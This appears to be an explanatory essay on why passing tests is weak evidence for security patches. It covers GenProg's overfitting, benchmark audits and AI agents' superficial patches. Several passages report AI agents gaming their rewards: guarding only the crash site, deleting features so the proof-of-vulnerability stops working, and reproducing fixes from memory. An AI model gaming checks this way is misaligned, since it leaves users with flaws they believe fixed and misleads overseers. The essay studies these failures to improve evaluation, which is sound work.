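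A crash doesn't show how much an attacker could gain. In one Linux flaw, the sanitizer reported only an illegal read, because it flags the first bad access. The program then wrote to memory using the same faulty position, and Anthropic's model built an exploit from that write. A complete exploit shows what an attacker could gain, because running it achieves the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues say they are very confident in the model's Linux exploits, because running them gives full control of the machine, but less confident in their own explanation of how the exploits work. Nobody could reasonably be more confident in a patch than in their understanding of the program, because they need that understanding to judge whether any other input reaches the flaw.

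Many valuable attacks, like the path traversal described earlier, cause no crash. A login function that admits someone without a password doesn't trigger the sanitizer either. Carlini and colleagues call such a mistake a logic bug, and say that they can't confirm logic bugs with the same near-perfect accuracy. In one of their examples, the Linux kernel deliberately reveals a memory address, which helps attackers get around a defence that depends on keeping such addresses secret. A test run can confirm that the address appears, but deciding that this is a flaw requires knowing what the kernel was supposed to keep secret. Like someone checking a patch, someone checking such an exploit needs a statement of intended behaviour, but only for one input.

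### Where a patch can be proved right

Tests can prove a universal statement if they cover every case. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point about functions with a finite set of possible inputs, and adds that Dijkstra knew it. Faster computers have also made larger exhaustive tests practical. Testing all 2^54 pairs of numbers in Dijkstra's multiplication example would take about seven months on one processor core at a billion multiplications per second, or less than a day on 300 cores.

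Reading the code can greatly reduce the number of cases left to test. In `read_note`, an over-read depends only on the length byte and the size of the message, whatever letters the note contains. For messages of up to 256 bytes, that leaves 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, which a computer can try in a fraction of a second. Longer messages can't cause an over-read, because the length byte never exceeds 255.

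A proof is even shorter. After the added line, `n` is at most `msg_size - 1`, so the copy stays inside the message. The proof covers every possible message and doesn't require running the program. Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text.

Software can do some of this reasoning automatically. Böhme notes that if a verifier finishes without finding a counterexample, the flaw is guaranteed to be absent for all inputs. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) points out that programmers have verified complete operating-system kernels, but full verification is often too expensive.

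A proof covers only the property it states. A proof that the note server never reads out of bounds would also hold for a version that refused every message. Proving that the server still does its job requires a precise specification of that job, which many projects lack. The program can also differ from its verified design. Böhme recounts that in 2017 a thief took $31 million from the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw in the implementation of a protocol whose design had been formally verified.

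*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which concerns the repeated testing and repair of AI systems' defences, adds that extending a guarantee to a family of attacks requires a specification and an argument that cover the family. It also warns that fixing the latest failure can undo an earlier repair, so testing only the newest attack is not enough.

A working exploit is stronger evidence than passing tests, and the gap is widest for memory errors in large programs such as FFmpeg, where one run confirms an exploit but nobody can test the patch on every input. The gap is smaller for logic bugs, because a successful exploit is harder to confirm, and for narrow properties of small functions, because a proof can cover every input. Fuzzers produce proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) in bulk mainly for memory errors, so automatic patch rewards are easiest to compute for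 the bugs where passing tests is the weakest evidence relative to an exploit.

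## Test-suite overfitting in automated program repair

In the early 2010s, well before language models could write code, researchers built tools that repaired ordinary bugs by trying small edits until the tests passed. In 2015, two groups checked such patches against other evidence and found that many were wrong. Any system that chooses patches by running tests can fail in the same way.

This failure is called test-suite overfitting. A patch overfits when it passes the tests used to build or select it but fails on other inputs that the specification covers. The cap at 100 on the note server is a small example. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

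### GenProg's search

The best-known of the early tools was GenProg, which Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *GenProg* (2012). It needs a program with a bug, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that pass. It then searches by genetic programming, a method modelled on biological evolution:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It concentrates its edits on statements that only the failing test reaches.
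2. It creates a population of variants of the program by making random edits.
3. It runs the tests on each variant and scores the variant by the tests it passes.
4. It keeps high-scoring variants, combines their edits and adds new random ones.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a variant passes every test or the time runs out.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested a version of GenProg with three equally likely edits: delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement, or replace a statement with such a copy. GenProg never wrote new statements because its designers assumed that a program with a mistake in one place probably does the same job correctly somewhere else. Tests that failed on the original program counted double in the score.

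This worked on nullhttpd, a small web server that, much like the note server, used the length stated in a request without checking it. An attacker could send a negative length and overflow a buffer. Another function in the program already checked the length, and GenProg repaired the flaw by copying that check. According to the 2012 description, a variant could also avoid crashing by no longer processing any requests, so the designers added a test that fetches an ordinary web page.

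Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source C programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per successful repair. They counted a defect as repaired if a patch passed the tests. The GenProg team had run further checks on an earlier, smaller set of repairs, including fuzzing and variants of the original attack inputs, and saw no sign that those patches worked only on the test inputs.

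### What the patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) retested GenProg's 414 published patches for the 105 defects. Only 110 passed the tests they had supposedly passed already. Five of those were correct, and they repaired two defects.

The 304 patches that failed had previously passed because of mistakes in the scoring. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the program's exit code, not the image it produced. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and the scorer ran it on the newly patched version. If the patch made PHP crash, the script crashed too, and the scorer recorded a pass. Recording that crash as a pass is the same error as counting an inconclusive PoV run as blocked.

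The remaining 110 patches did pass the tests, but 105 of them were wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote a new test for each wrong patch to expose its fault. They also found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches, however complicated they looked, had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`.

Often, the failing test was the only one that used a particular feature. Suppose the note server has the second function imagined earlier, for `#bin` notes, and the PoV attacks that function. A tool could insert `return -1;` as the function's first line. This would stop the PoV, but clients could no longer send `#bin` notes. All three regression tests would still pass because none of their notes begins with `#bin`.

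Some of the deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The tests included an input that the check wrongly rejected, but none that it should have rejected. The generated patches removed the check, which reintroduced an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

To see how much of GenProg's success came from deletion, the researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Each patch forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserts a `return`, or deletes a statement. Kali had fewer than 1,700 patches to try for each defect and usually took tens of minutes to find one that passed the tests. The table compares it with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE.

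| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the more elaborate tools on both counts. It produced some correct patches because deleting code is sometimes the right repair. For two of its three correct patches, the developers' own fix also only deleted an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for repairing programs, but they thought its patches could show developers where to look.

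They then reran GenProg with corrected scoring and the new tests. It produced 13 patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to any correct ones.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. GenProg's edits may have been unable to express most of the correct repairs. The search may also have had too little guidance, because most defects came with one failing test. The unpatched program already passed the others, so a variant could score better only by passing every test. RSRepair, which picks edits at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. An all-or-nothing reward likewise provides too little guidance in training when every attempt in a group fails.

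By the researchers' count, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was no bug to repair. This flaw makes the result of two correct repairs out of 105 look somewhat worse than it was, but it doesn't explain why 105 of 110 plausible patches were wrong.

### Separate tests for building and judging

Qi and colleagues had to examine each patch by hand. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting automatically. They used one set of tests to build each patch and evaluated it on another set withheld from the repair tool, a standard precaution from machine learning.

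This requires programs with two thorough test suites, so they used homework from an introductory C course. Their collection has 998 buggy versions of six programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. The instructor had written six to nine tests for each program from the assignment's description. The researchers made the other suite mostly with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's code and generates inputs to exercise all its branches. They ran it on the instructor's solutions.

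GenProg found a patch that passed the instructor's tests for 60% of the programs it tried to repair, and TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair) did so for 57%. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. The held-out suites had only six to ten tests, so a single failure lowers a patch's score by 10 to 17 percentage points, but a correct patch should have passed them all.

One of the patches shows how this happens. A student's median function failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg, working from the KLEE tests, removed one of the function's conditions and added this rule:

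```c
    if (n2 < n1) return n3;
```

The rule is wrong because it returns 8 for 6, 2 and 8, whose median is 6. The KLEE tests do not expose the error. Only one of the six has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test (2, 0 and 1) the third number happens to be the median. The patched function passed all six KLEE tests, up from five before the patch, but only five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six.

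Smith and colleagues also ran the tools with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructor's test suite. Patches built with more tests passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically clear, but the number of tests explained only a small part of the differences between patches.

The kind of test mattered more. The patches did much worse when the researchers swapped the suites, using the KLEE tests to build patches and the instructor's tests to judge them. The KLEE tests covered every branch of the reference solution, but a student's program can have different branches, and many of the generated inputs for the median program contained repeated numbers that hid mistakes. A suite with high coverage can therefore still miss a wrong patch.

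On held-out tests, GenProg barely improved programs that already passed most of their tests, and TrpAutoRepair often made them worse. This is discouraging for security repair, where the program usually works well except for one flaw. However, the programs were student assignments, which are very different from a large C project, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over.

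Shrinking each GenProg patch to its essential edits didn't reduce overfitting, and combining several GenProg patches by majority vote didn't significantly improve on single patches. The students, who could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed but not the tests themselves, also overfitted. Their final versions did not do significantly better on the held-out tests than the tools' patches.

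Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in tools that, instead of searching randomly, translate the tests into logical constraints and solve for code that satisfies them. These tools overfit because a constraint derived from a test contains no more information about the intended behaviour than the test does.

### Why wrong patches come first

The note server makes it possible to count how many patches a weak test suite lets through. Consider every patch of this form, where K is a whole number:

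```c
    if (n > K) return -1;
```

K must be at least 5, because the longest regression test has five letters, and at most 199, because the PoV sends the number 200. All 195 values in this range pass the basic check, and all are wrong. If a tool tried these patches and the correct length comparison in random order, the first to pass would be correct in one of 196 searches on average, or about 0.5% of the time.

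A regression test with a 150-letter note would rule out every K below 150 and leave 50 wrong patches. Another PoV, with the number 50 and a three-letter note, would then rule out those 50 as well. But a tool that can write longer conditions has other options:

```c
    if (n == 200 || n == 50) return -1;
```

A patch can pass every test by listing the PoVs, however many the tester adds. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues on similar grounds that overfitting is an inherent limit of the problem, because tests check correctness only in part without a full specification. The paper seems right that overfitting can't be eliminated, but how often it occurs still depends heavily on the tests and on how a tool chooses among the patches that pass.

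*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) measured both effects on real programs. It studied SPR and Prophet, two successors to GenProg that could write new conditions. In the standard setting, these conditions compared a variable with a value it had taken during the failing test. On the note server, this setting would allow `n == 200` but not a comparison of `n` with the message size.

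They used the same benchmark as Qi and colleagues but excluded the 36 deliberate changes, which left 69 defects. For 45 of these, no version of the search space contained a correct patch. For most of the others, the search space contained at most one. Plausible patches, which pass the tests, were far more common. In up to 12 hours of searching per defect, SPR in its standard setting found 2,558 plausible patches for programs other than PHP, of which eight were correct, and 197 for PHP, of which 15 were correct.

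Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's tests. PHP had 8,471 tests, while no other program in the benchmark had more than 773. For three PHP defects, the tests rejected every wrong patch that the tools tried. PHP differs from the other programs in more than its tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the counting argument.

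Enlarging a repair tool's search space often made its results worse. Prophet's standard search space contained correct patches for 19 defects, and its first passing patch was correct for 15 of them. The largest space covered ten times as many program statements and allowed more kinds of expression. It contained correct patches for 24 defects, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only six. For 11 of the others, a wrong patch passed first, and for the remaining seven, Prophet ran out of time.

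The order in which patches were tried also mattered. SPR and Prophet searched the same patches and ran the same tests, but SPR ordered the patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet ordered them by their likelihood of being correct, which it learned to estimate from past human repairs. In the standard search space, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 defects and Prophet's for 15, so learning from human repairs partly made up for the weak tests.

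ClearView, a tool for patching security flaws in running programs, also used information beyond a test suite. It inferred conditions that always held during a program's normal runs, such as a value never being negative, and enforced one of these when an attack violated it. Qi and colleagues judged that ClearView had stopped attacks on nine of ten Firefox vulnerabilities and that at least four of the nine patches were correct. No tool in the table did better, although ClearView addressed only certain kinds of flaw.

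### Whether language models changed this

A language model is trained on far more human repairs than Prophet was. Given the note server, it would probably propose the length comparison early, because programmers have written that check many thousands of times. It should be much less likely than GenProg to delete a function or compare `n` with 200. Yu and colleagues cite several works from 2023 and 2024 for the view that modern tools built on language models are less tailored to a particular project, because their training covers many codebases.

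Yu and colleagues object that this research doesn't explain why patches pass the tests yet miss the root cause, and that it mostly leaves out C and C++, where memory errors occur. They also suggest that a model that has learned common vulnerability patterns may repair the symptom rather than the cause. People very often repair a crash by adding a null check or a bounds check where it occurs, even when that is the wrong repair for the bug.

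There is also evidence that models rely on surface features of the code. *DynaFix* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of 11 models in which rewriting programs without changing their behaviour cut the repair rate by nearly half. In the paper's own example, a function adds up squared differences until the total overflows. Existing methods could repair it when the variables had informative names. When the names and structure were changed, the model followed a misleading error message and added a null check. This failure is not necessarily overfitting, but it suggests that knowledge of human repairs helps less when the code looks unfamiliar.

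Retrying can weaken the advantage further. In an invented example, suppose each attempt at an easy bug has a 60% chance of producing a correct patch and a 10% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes the tests. For a hard bug, the chances are 1% and 10%. With one attempt at each bug, about 75% of the patches that pass are correct. If the model makes up to 20 independent attempts at each and stops at the first that passes, it usually gets a passing patch for both bugs, but only about 49% of those patches are correct, because the retries mostly add wrong patches for the hard bug. The same effect will appear whenever passing the tests for a bug is much easier than repairing it.

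The largest body of evidence on ordinary bugs comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues reported to open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code. The scorer then runs the developers' tests, which the agent hasn't seen, and the regression tests. This check is stronger than the basic one for security patches, which leaves out the developers' tests.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. They identified 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. Correcting these errors affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened for quality.

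Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three tools on the same subset. The benchmark counted 7.8% of patches as correct even though they failed the developers' full test suite, because it ran only part of that suite. Their tool PatchDiff, which looks for tests on which a generated patch and the developers' patch behave differently, found such a difference for 29.6% of the plausible patches.

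A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, since an issue report often allows more than one behaviour. The researchers inspected the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimated that the faults together had raised the tools' reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

These results are far better than GenProg's, where 95% of plausible patches were wrong. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to language models, because the bugs, programming languages and tests also changed. The developers' hidden tests probably account for a good deal of it. The basic check on PVBench did not include such tests, and 42% of the patches it accepted failed the developers' tests.

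Repair systems are hard to compare for similar reasons. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 of them in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* and warn that results reported on the same benchmark may come from different subsets of tasks, different numbers of attempts and tests of different strength. Some systems are also given the bug's location.

### Tests that reject good patches

A test suite can also be too strict. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, choosing tasks that its models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required implementation details that weren't in the issue description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that weren't in the description.

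The audited tasks were a biased sample, since models often fail tasks with broken tests. But even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) would have broken tests. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure its most advanced models, partly because of the broken tests and partly because models could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory.

Adding tests to catch wrong patches can also make a suite reject correct ones. On the note server, a developer's test might require `read_note` to return exactly −1 for a malformed message. This test would catch the patch that caps at 100 if it used a small enough number, but it would also reject a sound patch that returned −2, even if every caller treats any negative value as an error. A model could then earn the reward only by guessing or remembering the developer's choice.

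## Patches that stop the known attack and leave the flaw

The note server's cap of 100 blocks the one message the repairer knew about, but an attacker can still read memory with a smaller number. Real patches fail this way too. Some repairers edit the wrong part of the program, as an AI agent did with a bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Others find the right place but write the wrong condition, as the developers of the Java library plexus-utils did in 2016.

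### mruby: a check in the wrong place

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries out the instructions. wwkenwong (2022), in *Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args*, reported a one-line Ruby program that crashed the virtual machine. The flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, is CVE-2022-1276. Rewritten for readability, the PoV does this:

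```ruby
s = "="
s[0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0, **{}] = 0
```

The second line assigns a value to part of a string. Programmers normally put one or two numbers in the brackets, for a position and a length. The PoV has thirteen, plus an empty set of keyword arguments, written `**{}`.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for repair agents, traces the crash to the way mruby passes arguments to a method. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered slot that the virtual machine can read. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide whether to expect an array.

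The PoV has 15 arguments: the thirteen numbers, the keyword set and the value to assign. The compiler handles the numbers first, so when keywords and a value are still to come, it has to start packing at 13. One line of the compiler used this limit, but the later line that triggered the packing tested only for 14. The compiler therefore left the arguments in separate registers and passed on a count of 15. The virtual machine treated the first argument as the address of an array and tried to read memory there. The sanitizer reported an illegal read at address 0x11, which is consistent with the program mistaking a very small number for an address.

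The top two functions on the crash stack were `mrb_get_args`, which reads a method's arguments, and `mrb_str_aset_m`, which assigns to part of a string. Both run during the second stage, after the compiler has finished, so the stack did not point to the faulty line in the compiler.

The developers repaired the compiler. In simplified form, they changed one condition:

```c
if (n == 14)               /* before */
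if (n == 13 || n == 14)    /* after  */
```

The commit message on GitHub's *codegen.c* page gives the reason, which is that two extra arguments are coming.

An AI agent that attempted the same repair added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, and did not change the compiler. `mrb_get_args` now checks that the first argument is an array before treating it as one. In the PoV, that argument is the number 0, so the illegal read doesn't happen and the PoV no longer works.

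The compiler still produces the wrong bytecode, and the agent changed only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments. Shen and colleagues found that a similar assignment to part of an array, rather than a string, still causes an out-of-bounds read.

The new check also fails when the first argument is a real array. Suppose a program passes an array containing 0 and "x" as the first argument, then twelve more numbers and the keywords. The virtual machine treats the array as the complete argument list, so the method receives only 0 and "x" and overwrites the string's first character with "x". The call should have been rejected for having too many arguments. The sanitizer can't detect this because every memory access is legal.

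### plexus-utils: a check with the wrong boundary

Many tools built around Maven, a build system for Java, depend on the Plexus-utils library. One of its functions unpacks archives such as zip files. The function originally joined each file's name, which can include folders, to the path of the destination folder and wrote the file there without any check. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so if an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the function could write it outside the destination.

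In 2016 the developers added a check that rejects a file unless its full path starts with the path of the destination folder. They used Java's `startsWith`, which compares two strings character by character and takes no account of where a folder's name ends. Iranmanesh and colleagues show how an attacker can get past it. Suppose the destination is `/tmp/x/target`:

| Name in the archive | Where the file would go | Starts with `/tmp/x/target` | Starts with `/tmp/x/target/` |
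|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/a.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/docs/a.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | No | No |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Yes | No |

The third file lands in a different folder next to the destination, but the 2016 check accepts it because the first 13 characters of its path match the destination's. An application that unpacked uploads into `/srv/app` and loaded plugins from `/srv/app-plugins` would let an attacker install a plugin this way. MITRE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), the catalogue entry for the remaining flaw, says the flaw lets an attacker run arbitrary code.

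The developers closed the gap in 2025, more than nine years after the first fix:

```java
if (!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
    && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath))
```

`File.separator` is the slash between folders. Adding it gives the comparison in the table's last column, which accepts only the first file. The second condition allows the destination folder itself, whose path has no slash at the end. The new check also compares canonical paths, in which Java has resolved any `..` and symbolic links.

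Unlike the agent in the mruby example, the developers in 2016 had found the right place to patch and understood the kind of attack, but they drew the boundary between allowed and forbidden paths incorrectly. More PoVs of the original kind wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the check correctly rejects `../../escape.txt` and any longer chain that ends above the destination. A tester would have had to think of trying a neighbouring folder with a similar name.

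### Why agents patch near the crash

A repair agent for memory errors usually starts from a sanitizer report, so it makes sense for the agent to read the functions on the crash stack first. Editing those functions is often right too, since roughly 60% of fixes change them.

The basic check gives an agent little reason to look further, because a patch that only stops the PoV earns the same reward of 1 as one that repairs the mruby compiler. The sanitizer reported one illegal memory access, so a condition that skips this access will usually stop the PoV. To repair the compiler, an agent would have to work out why the virtual machine had received separate arguments, find the wrong number in another part of the project, and risk breaking programs that used to work.

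Telling agents to repair the root cause doesn't solve this. The prompt that Shen and colleagues used for their benchmark asked twice for a root-cause repair, but the agents still produced many patches that only guarded the crash site. The prompt also supplied a command that replays the PoV and described a valid fix as one that eliminates any sanitizer errors or crashes. The researchers didn't compare this prompt with one that omitted the root-cause request, so the request's effect is unknown.

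Agents also have trouble finding the root cause. Wang and colleagues ran PatchAgent ten times on each bug and examined 24 bugs that it never managed to patch. For nine of them, it didn't find or examine the place where the developers had made their fix. For another nine, it read the correct line but edited something else, which the researchers attribute to the amount of unrelated code it had also read. For the last six, it worked on the correct line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. These results don't show how often agents settle for a superficial patch, because PatchAgent failed even the basic check on all 24 bugs.

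Shen and colleagues measured that more directly on SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs that scores each patch by replaying one PoV. OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks, and 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack. A high share is expected, because the developers had also edited a crash-stack function in about 69% of the tasks. In the other 92 tasks, the developers had made their fix elsewhere, but 64% of the agent's patches still edited a crash-stack function and blocked the PoV.

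Some of these patches, about 59 in all, may be sound, since location alone doesn't determine whether a patch is correct. A crash stack goes all the way up to `main`, so it can include a reasonable function to repair even if the developers chose another.

PATCHBENCH provides better evidence because it tests what the patches do. It consists of flaws that developers fixed in code outside the crash stack, and it runs each patch on additional PoVs and on harmless inputs. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced 81 patches that blocked the original PoV but failed these further tests. Shen and colleagues classified 41 of them as incomplete local checks, in which the agent added something like a bounds check, a null check or an early return near the reported crash, but other inputs could still reach the flaw. The proportion was similar for other agents, at 47 of 87 for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude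 Opus 4.8 and 39 of 72 for the open-source agent OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

One of these patches was for RDKit, a chemistry library in which malformed input could overflow an array. Codex enlarged the array just before the program wrote to it. That stopped this overflow, but other inputs carried the same malformed values into different arrays and crashed the program there. The developers of the note server would have the same problem if they gave one function a larger buffer and left the length byte unchecked.

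The benchmark's tasks have misleading crash stacks, so incomplete local checks are probably less common in patches for flaws in general. Such checks may also be harder to avoid than one would infer from the figures, because people who know the code well write them too.

### Incomplete fixes by developers

Yin and colleagues reported in 2011 that roughly 15–25% of the fixes they sampled from several operating systems, covering all kinds of bugs, were faulty. In 2017, researchers looked at security fixes in open-source projects. They searched version histories for later commits that referred back to an earlier fix, and read 50 of the cases they found. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. Developers took half a year to complete the typical incomplete fix in the sample. The true rates are probably higher, because the search could find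 a later fix only if its commit message mentioned the vulnerability or the first fix.

Other researchers who examined incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel identified three common causes: the developer was misled by superficial features of the crash, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new logical error. The agent's mruby patch fits the first two well, because it treated the crash as the problem and left the other argument-reading routines unchanged.

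Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the official fixes for 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. They wrote attack inputs by hand and ran them on each program before and after the fix. For 40 of the vulnerabilities (about 40%), at least one input that worked before the fix still worked after it. This is much higher than 7%, partly because the researchers searched for failures instead of waiting for developers to notice them. But it isn't an estimate for security fixes in general, because the researchers used only vulnerabilities they could reproduce. An input that still works may also exploit something the original report didn't cover.

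To find out whether the gaps mattered, they compared them with each project's later history. They could determine what happened to 23 gaps that fell within the scope of the original report. The developers had closed 14 of these, a median of just over two years after the first fix. The longest, in plexus-utils, took nine and a half years. In 12 of the 14 cases, the later commit or the issue it closed described the same defect, so the developers evidently saw it as a mistake and did not remove it by chance while tidying the code.

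The other nine gaps were still open in August 2026, 1.5 to 10 years after the fixes that should have closed them. One is in a widely used tool that scans software for vulnerable dependencies. Iranmanesh and colleagues reported all nine to the projects. They caution that an open gap isn't always exploitable, because an attacker may have no way to send input to the affected function. The time between two commits can be a poor guide to the risk for users. In AntiSamy, a Java library, the second fix came only 13 days after the first, but the project published two releases with the gap in that time.

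### The developers' fix as a standard

Researchers often judge an AI system's patch against the developers' fix, since few other records show what the program should do. Any flaw in that fix then makes the score unreliable too. A reward for similarity would give full marks to a copy of the 2016 plexus-utils check and deduct points for adding the missing slash. A developer's test from 2016 would probably have tried `../escape.txt` but not a neighbouring folder, because whoever wrote it would have had the same attack in mind as whoever wrote the fix.

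A benchmark that includes only attacks the official fix blocks also gives no extra credit to a patch that blocks more. In one of the experiments by Iranmanesh and colleagues, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 produced some patches like this. It repaired each program in a single pass, with no PoV to work from. On 15 of the 40 vulnerabilities whose official fixes had gaps, including the one in Plexus-utils, its patch blocked every attack in the researchers' collection that the official fix had let through.

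An agent may instead reproduce the official fix from memory, including whatever that fix missed. Shen and colleagues compared three agents' SEC-bench patches with the developers' and found that 25% were similar enough to suggest memorisation. Some of these matches may be coincidence, because many programmers would independently write the same one-line bounds check.

Sometimes the supposed fix doesn't address the flaw. ARVO, a dataset of reproducible vulnerabilities, lists a commit to the graphics library Skia as the repair for a buffer overflow. According to Shen and colleagues, the commit only deleted a setting that controlled the size of one type of value. This changed how the fuzzing program interpreted its input, so the old PoV no longer reached the overflow, which was still there. The commit had passed the usual test for such datasets, in which the PoV must crash the program before the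 commit and not after it. The basic check accepts an AI system's patch on the same evidence.

It can also be unclear which fix should serve as the reference. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) study vulnerabilities that developers fixed with several patches, and say such sets of patches are difficult to analyse and apply. A dataset that recorded only the first commit for plexus-utils would treat the faulty check as correct.

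Shen and colleagues dealt with these problems by inspecting the fix for every task in their benchmark. They discarded tasks whose fix missed the root cause and removed unrelated changes from the rest. Wang and colleagues, who consider developers' patches an unreliable standard, had experts judge the final patches. But they still used the developers' patches to define the correct location in their study of 24 bugs. Both approaches require expert labour, which automatic scoring was meant to save.

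The developers' fix is still a much better guide to whether a patch is correct than a single PoV. In mruby, the basic check accepted the agent's incorrect patch as well as the developers' correct fix. Running both versions on a call whose first argument was an array would have shown the difference, even though neither would have crashed.

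## Patches that remove or change functionality

A repair agent can keep a PoV from crashing the program by deleting the code the PoV reaches, or by making the program stop before running that code. The program still builds and the sanitizer reports no error, so only the regression tests can reveal the missing functionality.

Shen and colleagues point out that those tests often don't exercise the code around the flaw. Le and colleagues had three generations of Claude models repair their 112 bugs. For each model, about 95–97% of the patches passed the regression tests, but many failed the developers' tests. Deletion also requires little understanding of the program, which is how Kali, the 2015 tool that could only remove functionality, did about as well as more elaborate tools.

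A patch that removes or changes functionality can remove a feature, which users soon notice, or disable a safety check, which they may not notice until someone attacks the program.

### Deleting a feature

nDPI is an open-source library that identifies what kind of traffic is passing through a network. Most web traffic uses the encryption protocol TLS, but the first messages of a connection can reveal details such as the name of the website, and nDPI extracts them. In one of the tasks that Shen and colleagues built, copying these details could overflow a buffer. Buttercup, a repair system from the security company Trail of Bits, deleted the entire block that extracted them.

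The PoV no longer worked because the program no longer copied anything. A network monitor built on the patched library would keep running but lose those details for every connection, including legitimate ones. Security teams use these details to spot suspicious traffic, so the patch could make a network less safe.

More PoVs aimed at the deleted block would not expose this mistake, because a patch that blocks too many inputs passes all of them. They can expose a patch that blocks too few inputs, such as the first plexus-utils fix.

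### Rejecting valid inputs: PHP's range()

Agents also add checks that are broader than the flaw, though Shen and colleagues found this less often than checks that are too narrow. A bug in the programming language PHP shows how hard an overly broad check can be to detect.

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two ends, which can be numbers, strings or one of each. For example, `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2 and 3, and `range('a', 'e')` gives the letters a to e. If either end is a floating-point number, such as 9.9, the result is a list of floating-point numbers, according to the reference site PHP.Watch. `range(9.9, '0')` should therefore count down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of one, but it crashed PHP until version 8.3.3 fixed the bug, according to the release notes reproduced by Linux Compatible.

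The function has to decide whether to list numbers or characters. In simplified form, the faulty code did this:

```c
if (start_tag >= STRING_TAG || end_tag >= STRING_TAG) {
    if (start_tag + end_tag < 2 * STRING_TAG) {
        /* list numbers */
    } else {
        /* read both ends as text and list characters */
    }
}
```

PHP labels each type of value with a numeric type tag, which is 4 for a whole number, 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. The tags of two strings add up to 12, and the programmer evidently expected the tags of any pair that included a number to add up to less.

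Yu and colleagues and Le and colleagues both explain the crash as a floating-point number paired with an array. But the developers' test for the bug passes the string `'0'`, and PHP 8.3 rejects real arrays, a change that Banyard (2023) proposed in *Define proper semantics for range() function*. The function therefore seems to borrow the tag 7 for a string containing a single digit, which could stand for either a number or a character. On that reading, the sums work out as follows:

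| Call | Tags | Sum | What the faulty code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range('a', 'e')` | 6 + 6 | 12 | Listed letters, correctly |
| `range(9, '0')` | 4 + 7 | 11 | Listed numbers, correctly |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | 5 + 7 | 12 | Read 9.9 as text and crashed |

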